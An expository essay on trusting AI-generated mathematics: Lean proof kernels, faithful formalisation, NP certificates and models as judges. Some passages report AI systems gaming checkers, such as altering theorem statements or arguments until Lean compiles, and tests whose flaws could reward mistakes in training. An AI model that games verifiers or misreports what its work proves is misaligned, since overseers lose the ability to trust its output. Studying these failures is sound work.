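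In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renewed the attack after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They argue that checking never ends, because a mathematician who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the AI's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on compilers, which showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough to trust the program, because the tools that process the code may be corrupt.

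Pollack had conceded part of this in 1997, agreeing that the process never reaches certainty. Even if someone verified all the software and hardware, the verification would be another enormous formal proof that needed its own checker. But he doesn't think ordinary proofs reach certainty either, since most mathematicians have at some point believed a proof and later found an error in it. He also rejects the claim that a formal proof has to be taken on faith, because the community can check it independently.

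The events of 2026 mostly support Pollack. DeMillo and Lipton list too many things that must be trusted. The AI's reasoning doesn't need to be right, because the kernel checks its output. The statement and its definitions must be translated correctly, but a mistranslated proof step either fails the check or is valid anyway. DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as evidence that the automated pipeline is unreliable. The withdrawals are evidence against the AI's unchecked mathematics, but the three that Buzzard describes on Xena, all because of a sign error, were of papers with no Lean code, so no proof checker had passed them.

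DeMillo and Lipton also give the wrong reason for nanoda missing the error in the Collatz episode. They blame "shared architectural blind spots" and cite Paulson, but Paulson wrote only that nanoda had failed to detect the error, and according to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. The difference matters because running both programs would have been pointless if they had shared a blind spot. Since their bugs were separate, an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. Lean4lean would have been a better example, because it did share the kernel's flaw.

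The concern is better founded for shared libraries. If a false lemma entered Mathlib through a kernel bug, anyone could use it to prove anything, and many proofs could come to depend on it before someone noticed. But the remedy is unusually easy. Once developers fix the bug, they can recheck the whole library, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Journals have no comparable way to find every paper that relies on a mistaken lemma.

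DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for interesting theorems, whose definitions are constantly revised. Formal provers have accepted proofs of both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

The 1979 thesis holds up best in its claim that confidence comes from a community. Hulin, Gopinathan and Selsam looked for faults in the kernel, other people wrote rival checkers, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library before the communities certified it. Confidence in that proof built up gradually, over about a day. The criticism focused on the checkers and the statement, and hardly at all on the argument. DeMillo and Lipton would reply that this leaves out what makes a proof worth having, because an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, whether it was verified. They challenge AI companies to present one result at a meeting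 of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. That would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result and its definitions, but a poor way to find a mistake millions of lines into a proof.

### Small trusted checkers outside mathematics

Some election audits, like a proof kernel, use a simple procedure to check the output of a complicated machine. Suppose a scanner counts 100,000 paper ballots and reports that Ann beat Bob with 55% of the vote. Auditors draw ballots at random, read each one by eye and put it back. They start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.1 for every vote for Ann and by 0.9 for every vote for Bob, and confirm Ann's win if the number reaches 20. If Ann didn't win, each draw leaves the number the same or lower on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If Ann did get 55%, the audit needs about 600 ballots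 on average. If the number stays low, officials count all the ballots by hand.

The auditors don't need to trust the scanner or its software, just as a kernel's users don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. They do need to trust that the boxes hold all the ballots that voters cast and no others, that the draw was random and that the paper records what voters chose. Observers can watch the draw and the reading of the ballots, but they can't reconstruct the contents of a box that went missing on the way to the warehouse. The audit also has a known risk of up to 5%, which officials can lower by reading more ballots, while nobody can put a comparable figure on the risk of relying on a proof checker.

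Laboratory standards provide a similar check on measuring instruments. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can buy a solution with a certified lead content, run it through the instrument and see whether the reading falls within the stated tolerance. This takes one extra measurement and no knowledge of how the instrument works. The laboratory still has to trust the body that certified the solution and assume that the solution hasn't changed in storage. It also has to assume that the instrument responds to lead in the same way when the sample is tap water, which contains other dissolved substances.

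A kernel checks every proof it accepts, whereas the standard checks the instrument on only one known solution at one moment. The instrument could drift an hour later. Even if it works perfectly, a technician could fill the sample bottle from the wrong tap.

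## How do we know the formal statement says what was meant?

A proof checker can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, and running a second checker won't catch the mistake. Nagashima (2026), in *ProofStudio*, uses "validation" to mean deciding whether a statement captures what people intended. Readers have to do this themselves, and the difficulty depends largely on how much they have to read.

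### Short statements need a library

According to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the kernel checks the proofs, so anyone who wants to check the meaning of the ten results OpenAI published in August has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

A statement can be this short only if its terms already have reviewed definitions elsewhere, as `riemannZeta` does in Mathlib. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of several famous results, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who proves a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state needs a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement is right.

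Mathematicians took years to build up this stock of definitions. In *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Buzzard recalls that in 2017 no proof assistant had basic notions such as smooth manifolds, and he blames mathematicians for taking no interest. He advised anyone who wanted to state research-level results to first formalise the mathematics in a full undergraduate degree.

### One wrong symbol

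Buzzard's post on Xena includes this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

An author might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ." Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, which would make the same statement true. To fix it in Lean, the author can let a, b and c range over ℕ+, Mathlib's symbol for the positive whole numbers.

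This mistake would probably be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose the author types ∃ ("there exist") instead of ∀ ("for all"). The statement is now true if even one choice of a, b, c and n satisfies the condition, and a = b = c = 1 with n = 3 does, since 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The kernel would accept a very short proof, even if the author named the result `FermatsLastTheorem`.

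The order of the symbols matters too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its end points, like the set of all numbers from 0 to 1.) In a faithful version, there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Swapping "there is a point x" and "for every y" produces the claim that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

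Another version omits the condition that the set is not empty, and is false because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. The English sentence also omits this condition. Mathematicians assume it without thinking, so a translator who copies the sentence word for word produces a false statement.

### When the statement runs to thousands of lines

An expert can find a mistake in a single line by reading it, but this is much harder in the 10,000 or more lines of new code behind the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture. That code has to define notions such as the cycle class map, which connects geometric shapes inside a space to algebraic data about the whole space.

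The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that already has a formal proof. Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem is that each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced the formal proof. Its main statement takes only a few lines, but the file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these are crucial because they contain the definitions. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's versions carefully.

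He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument has some force, though it sounds circular. If the library had defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the theorem's list. The theorem would be false and would have no valid proof. The argument is weaker when a definition is loose enough to let in extra groups, because that could make the theorem easier to prove. The proof would then be no evidence that the definition was right.

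### When the code states a different theorem

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October released 722 papers covering 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, and two of those depended on the third, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

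Lean code beside a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main claim. Buzzard says 290 of OpenAI's results have Lean code, and in around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the paper's main result.

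OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalisations were still incomplete. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition and presentation of future releases. The main theorems of those 38 or so papers depend on the written arguments alone, and readers can discover this only by comparing each paper's main theorem with the formal statement.

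### A correct proof beside a wrong argument

Even when the code does prove the main theorem, the argument in the paper can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a cubic polynomial:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is non-negative whenever x ≥ −1. A deliberately bad proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The claim is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when −1 ≤ x < 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

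They gave the bad proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof that used the correct factorisation instead. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result will tend to replace an argument that doesn't work with one that does, because Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument.

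Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. One lemma in the paper concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. N stands for taking the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the code then give different bounds:

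| Source | Bound |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| OpenAI's Lean code | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper needs control of four extra derivatives of F, and the code needs five, because the two proofs sum the waves that make up F differently. Undoing N can enlarge a wave of frequency k by up to a constant times 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives guarantee that the waves in F shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³ after the enlargement. In two dimensions, the sum of these over all frequencies is finite because the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead, so it needs a fifth derivative.

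The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more of F, so the kernel's check doesn't cover the bound in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate involving pressure, where the code proves a different bound by a different method. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check of the written proof.

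They are right about that, but the extra derivative does no harm to the final theorem, since the Lean proof reaches it with the weaker bound. Readers who want to cite the four-derivative bound or learn the paper's method do need a referee or a formal version of the lemma itself. Such readers could state the lemma separately and require a proof of exactly that statement, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did with the five theorems in the Riemann challenge file.

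### Could a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in a certain sense, a perfect translator is impossible. They imagine a textbook author who lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and numbers them e = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The author picks one, pₑ, and takes three steps.

1. Let nₑ be the least natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
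2. Let rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1).
3. Then, obviously, (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The last step is school algebra and holds for any number, but nₑ might not exist. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no least n without a solution. The author's "obvious" claim is then about a number that doesn't exist, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

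Lean's usual function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, for the same reason that Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1. A careless translation therefore makes nₑ equal to 0 and rₑ equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

To avoid such mistakes in every case, a translator would have to determine whether nₑ exists for each e. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this when there are nine or more unknowns x₁, …, xₖ. Even a program supplied with correct answers to the halting problem could not do it. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can answer it in every case. They make the problem of determining whether nₑ exists harder without limit by adding further layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of nₑ. This is what they mean when they call faithful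 autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is about a translator that must always give an answer and always be right. A practical translator can sometimes reply that it doesn't know, and the paper agrees that a trustworthy one would have to. The obstacle is a hard question about polynomials, which would stop a human translator too. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and the translator can then translate that proof too. So the result rules out a guarantee for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

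### How often AI translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this on statements from four university textbooks. AI systems translated the statements without proofs. If a translation compiled, two AI judges compared it with the original, and people reviewed many of the judges' decisions. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents formalised 20 whole research papers on optimisation, including the proofs. Four experts then checked the formal statements against the papers, with two experts on each paper.

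| Translator | Material | Wrong translations found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer (2025) | 217 textbook statements | 20.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agent built on GPT-5.2 | 227 textbook statements | 23.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| A leading autoformaliser | Graduate-level analysis | 19% | *The Faithfulness Gap* |
| Agents built on GPT-5.6-Terra | 494 items from 20 papers | 4.3% | Bai and colleagues |
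| GPT-6 Astra | 227 textbook statements | 0.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 textbook statements | 1.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

The last two rows are minimums. They come from an AI review that covered only the translations a judge had rejected, and Opus 5.5 itself ran part of that review. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement is large.

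Compiling is a poor guide to whether a translation is right, partly because a model can get rid of an error message by changing what the theorem claims. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback helped a lot, but the number of compiled translations the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

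The Lean versions of all 20 papers that Bai and colleagues tested compiled with complete proofs, yet 21 statements were wrong. The errors were spread over seven papers, with as many as 6 of 24 statements wrong in one paper. One wrong statement came from a remark that a moving point settles down to a limit if a certain function has a technical property. The Lean version assumed the property and concluded the same property, so its proof was just `id`, the function that returns whatever it receives. An AI agent assigned to check meaning had passed this statement.

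In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had formalised 26 textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. It too had relied mainly on AI reviewers. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Jack McCarthy looked at a book with a reported success rate of 56% and couldn't find a target statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results Meta had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib.

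### Four ways to catch a misstatement

Expert review is the most general defence, because an expert can notice that a theorem is too weak, too strong or about something else. It works best on short statements, and experts don't always agree. One of the textbook theorems is that a non-empty collection of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The original assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix for those that don't have one. The collection containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean version is false. The three human reviewers gave the Lean version 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

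Testing on known cases would have exposed this mistake, and substituting zeros exposes the one in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For the simple groups, someone could check that the library's version of the smallest sporadic group has the correct 7,920 elements. Checking that something satisfies a theorem's conditions is also useful, because a theorem with impossible conditions is true but useless. But a definition can pass every test that people think of and still be wrong in other cases.

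Proving expected consequences can even show that a definition is the right one. Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function, `riemannZeta`, equals the original infinite sum wherever that sum has a finite value, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, which is arbitrary. The two theorems therefore show that `riemannZeta` is the right function, however complicated its definition is. Few definitions have such a convenient test, and someone has to know which properties are enough.

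The remaining defence is to have two people or AI systems write the statement separately, then use Lean to try to prove the versions equivalent. This catches slips that only one of them makes. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. Lean confirmed that 113 were equivalent. The search ended without a proof for the other 70, which may or may not differ. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so "2 + 2 = 4" can be proved equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem once both have proofs. Their tool therefore required the proof of each statement to use the other. Even a proof that meets this requirement can't rule out a misunderstanding that both translators share, such as the belief that ℕ starts at 1.

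### Precise statements outside mathematics

Scientists also have to turn an idea into a claim that other people can check. "Coffee improves memory" is too vague to test. Before collecting any data, a careful team would write down a more precise version: adults who take 200 milligrams of caffeine will remember more words from a list of 20, an hour later, than adults who take a placebo. Forecasters attach rules for deciding the outcome to their questions for a similar reason. Established memory tests play a role like Mathlib's, because other researchers have already examined them. But while Mathlib's theorems identify its zeta function, no theorem shows that remembering a list of words is the same as memory. If the experiment succeeds, readers still have to judge how far the result applies to forgetting names or revising for an exam.

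A contract for "500 chairs in good condition by 1 June" is exact about the number and the date. Lawyers keep such terms short by using definitions and standard phrases that courts have interpreted before. They often leave words like "good condition" open deliberately, because nobody can list every possible scratch in advance and a judge can settle any dispute later. If both sides agreed on 500 chairs but the typist wrote 5,000, an English court can order the document corrected. A kernel checks only the text, so it takes Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a claim that includes zero, whatever its author meant. This strictness lets everyone know before the check exactly what it will cover, while the parties to a contract may have to wait for a judgment.

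Requests for advice are harder still to make precise. Someone who asks a friend "Should I take the job in Leeds?" may be worried about moving away from an ill parent. The friend could turn the question into "Which job leaves more money after rent?" and answer that correctly with a spreadsheet, without addressing the worry. It is hard to compare the new question with the intended one because the person may work out what they want only by talking about it, which may take most of the conversation. Mathematicians sometimes revise their questions too, as they did when counterexamples led them to change the definition of a polyhedron, but they have to settle on one statement before a kernel can check a proof of it.

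## Why is checking cheaper than finding, and which other tasks share this?

Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Once Sutherland had exported the proof to a file, the fastest checker verified it in minutes.

Checking a written-out proof takes little computation because the checker never has to choose what to try next. The toy checker reads each line, looks up the lines it cites and compares formulas, so a proof with twice as many lines of the same length takes about twice as long to check. Checking is this quick only if the proof contains every step. Lean's kernel unfolds definitions, so a very short proof by `rfl` can require an enormous calculation whose steps aren't in the file.

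### Searching for a proof

A program can search for a proof by running the checker on every possible string of symbols, shortest first. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If not, the program runs for ever, and the person waiting can't tell which case they are in. It follows from work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 that, in any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

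We also can't calculate how long to keep looking for a proof. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by computing f(n) and checking every string up to that length. No program can do this for every statement, so for any computable limit, however fast it grows with n, some provable statement has only longer proofs.

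In practice, people want proofs short enough to write down, so they can ask the narrower question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always answer this, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100, which is too many to check one by one. The narrower question is NP-complete, a term whose definition uses the idea of a certificate.

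### Certificates and NP

A certificate is extra data, supplied with an answer, that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if some checking program meets these conditions:

- When the answer is yes, at least one certificate makes the program accept.
- When the answer is no, no certificate does.
- The certificate's length and the program's running time are at most polynomial in the length of the question, which means that they grow no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube.

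For the question about proofs of at most n symbols, the certificate is the proof itself. (The length of the question here includes the limit n.)

The standard example is satisfiability. Four variables, a, b, c and d, can each be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes all eight clauses in this table true.

| Clause | A true part when a and c are true, b and d false |
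|---|---|
| a or not b or c | a |
| not a or b or not d | not d |
| not a or not b or d | not b |
| a or not c or d | a |
| b or c or d | c |
| a or b or not d | a |
| not b or not c or not d | not b |
| not a or c or not d | c |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, and only the one in the table works. Someone who tries them in turn may have to go through all 16, while someone who is given the right one only has to check eight clauses. With 100 letters and 800 clauses, the checker reads only 2,400 entries, but there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Real solvers skip most assignments and often finish far sooner, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

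A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is searching for short proofs. "Some assignment makes this formula true" is itself a mathematical statement, and a working assignment gives a short proof of it. If no assignment works, the statement has no proof in a sound system. So anyone with a fast way to find short proofs could also solve satisfiability quickly.

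The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is yes. Adding a ninth clause to the table, "not a or b or not c", leaves no assignment that works. One could prove this by listing all 16 assignments with a broken clause beside each, but the list doubles in length with every extra letter. No known kind of certificate stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

### What nobody has proved

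The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. If they are the same, a program could also find short proofs in polynomial time, though the polynomial might be too large for the program to be useful. Lance Fortnow, replying to a reader under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), expects that any solution will have to be surprising, because the usual tools won't work.

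Many researchers had relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three entries in each clause, as in the table. The hypothesis was that, for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n letters in cⁿ steps. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) describes as roughly exp(n/√log n). By 1 November Computational Complexity (2026) was discussing the consequences of this result and a similar one by Anthropic.

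The new running time eventually falls below cⁿ for every c greater than 1, but grows much faster than any polynomial. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.307ⁿ steps. If Aaronson's rough formula were exact, with natural logarithms, the new algorithm would be faster than these only above about a million letters, where both would take far too long to run. The refutation therefore doesn't make hard searches practical, but it shows that a widely held belief about the difficulty of search was wrong, which is a reason for some caution about P and NP too.

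### A counterexample anyone can check

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers to another list using only addition and multiplication. From a map's derivatives one can calculate its Jacobian determinant, and where this isn't zero, the map keeps nearby points apart. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

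P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some routine calculus to confirm. It also sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. At (0, 0, −1/4) almost everything vanishes and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, which gives:

- P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
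- Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. They note that a Lean version also appeared that day.

Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and explains why blind search would probably have failed. P has degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and every coefficient except the constant one had to be zero. Tao counts 1,299 of these conditions, though the formula in his post gives 1,329. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three of them have 360, far fewer than the number of conditions.

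He also gives an explanation that makes the map less surprising, though nobody needed it to accept the counterexample. The map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three points share one image.

The check was this easy because the conjecture was false, and one map is enough to refute a claim about all maps. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

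### Which other tasks come with a certificate?

Here are six tasks, with what someone who claims success could hand over.

| Task | What they hand over | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a large number | The factors | Multiply them |
| Fit a school's exams into ten days | The timetable | Look for clashes |
| Make a chemical compound | The recipe | Follow it in a laboratory and analyse the product |
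| Propose a scientific hypothesis | A prediction | Run an experiment |
| Write an essay | The text and its references | Look up the facts and assess the argument |
| Choose a strategy | The plan | Work out how others might respond |

A number's factors are an ideal certificate because they are much easier to check than to find. Finding a factor of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, the last of them by 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that internet security depends on this difference for much larger numbers. He also gives the example of differential equations, where someone can guess a solution and check it by substituting it into the equation. For instance, e^(3x) solves y′ = 3y, because its derivative is 3e^(3x).

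A ten-day timetable is equally easy to check, but it shows only that ten days are enough. If nine days are too few, there may be no short proof of that.

A chemist who has a recipe for a compound can skip the long search for a route that works, but checking the recipe still takes materials and perhaps days of work. A hypothesis can take much less effort to propose than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can suggest in seconds but which would take years to test. He also says that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. References make the facts easier to check, but they don't help a reader judge whether the essay is any good.

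Strategy is hard to check even when the rules are exact. To show that White can force a win from some chess position, a player needs an answer to every reply by Black. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, five moves produce 30⁵ sequences, or about 24 million. A company planning a price cut doesn't have a complete list of its competitors' possible replies.

### The verifier's law

Wei thinks differences like these largely determine what AI will learn to do. His verifier's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A fast and accurate checker allows many more rounds of this.

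Once the formal statement is fixed, a proof kernel meets the first four of Wei's five criteria. It doesn't meet the fifth, a continuous scale for ranking solutions, because it only accepts or rejects each proof, but Wei points out that averaging over many problems produces a continuous score.

The law's "proportional" can't be taken literally, because nobody has a unit for "verifiable", and anyone can defend the second part by calling an unsolved task impossible. But after the formal proofs of 2026, the law seems a good rough guide to which tasks AI would master first.

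Wei gives examples of tasks that are about as hard to check as to do. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. But a task can seem hard to check only because people haven't thought of a better method. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) write in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product, but Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. To check whether A × B = C, choose a random column r of zeros and ones, then compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds, each with a new random column, miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing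 the product the ordinary way. For the 4 × 4 matrices that Lu and colleagues used, the method saves almost no work.

People can also prepare quick checks in advance, such as answer keys or tests for programs. AI models increasingly write these too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models that were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, because the tests included requirements nobody had asked for. A model trained against such tests would learn to meet those requirements.

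A plausible wrong answer can be easier to produce than to detect. Someone who hides a back door in a program needs only one input that opens it, while a reviewer has to show that no input does. Fast checks of ordinary behaviour won't help much, and training a model to pass them could reward it for mistakes they miss.

### How much better do language models judge than answer?

A language model that judges an answer usually has no certificate to check, but it may still judge answers better than it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish the computational gap behind NP from a factual gap, which exists because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. They add an aesthetic gap, since people can recognise great prose that they couldn't write. The table gives measurements for several kinds of task.

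| Task and model | Producing | Judging | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 | 50% right | Accepted 80% of true scores, rejected 88% of false ones | Davidson and colleagues |
| Picking words that fit a rule, Qwen2.5 (largest version) | Score of 0.48 | Score of 0.77 | Chen and colleagues |
| University-level proofs, GPT-5.5 | 64.5% undergraduate, 48.9% doctoral | Accepted 78.9% of valid proofs, rejected 73.3% of invalid ones | Kong and colleagues |
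| University-level proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% undergraduate, 40.0% doctoral | Accepted 96.4% of valid proofs, rejected 37.9% of invalid ones | Kong and colleagues |

The proof results come from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote proofs for 245 problems, and an automatic grader trained on expert marks assessed them. For the judging test, a filter removed AI-written proofs that were easy to judge, and experts marked the remaining 888. Both models in the table now have stronger successors.

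The two middle columns are not directly comparable, because part of the gap between them comes from the form of the question. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. *Hard2Verify* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by having models solve hard mathematics problems and then judge each of their own steps. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, and the models consistently did better.

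The word task also shows that the gap between checking and finding can depend on whether a model is allowed to reason first. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models had to answer without reasoning, they were better at judging single words than at listing all the words that fitted. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01.

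*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tests a task closer to advice by inserting contradictions into descriptions of people's taxes. In one description, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately. GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621 anyway, although its instructions allowed it to give no answer. The four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of such cases, but when asked separately whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75–83%.

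Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a judge had accepted it. Judging helped more with mathematics, 3-SAT and Sudoku than with questions of fact. They explain the puzzle results by saying that 3-SAT and Sudoku take exponential time to solve. The October algorithm has made that claim out of date for 3-SAT, and it was a doubtful explanation for these puzzles anyway, because the formulas had at most eight letters, giving at most 256 assignments to try, and the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells. A more likely explanation is that a wrong answer to a puzzle breaks a definite rule, and the judge can find the violation.

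They also found that judges did better on answers from other families of models than on answers from their own family, because they tended to accept mistakes that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), a model judging wrong answers to mathematics problems rejected 68% of those from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

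Even a fairly accurate judge can be nearly useless when correct answers are rare. Let p be the share of candidate proofs that are right, t the share of right ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

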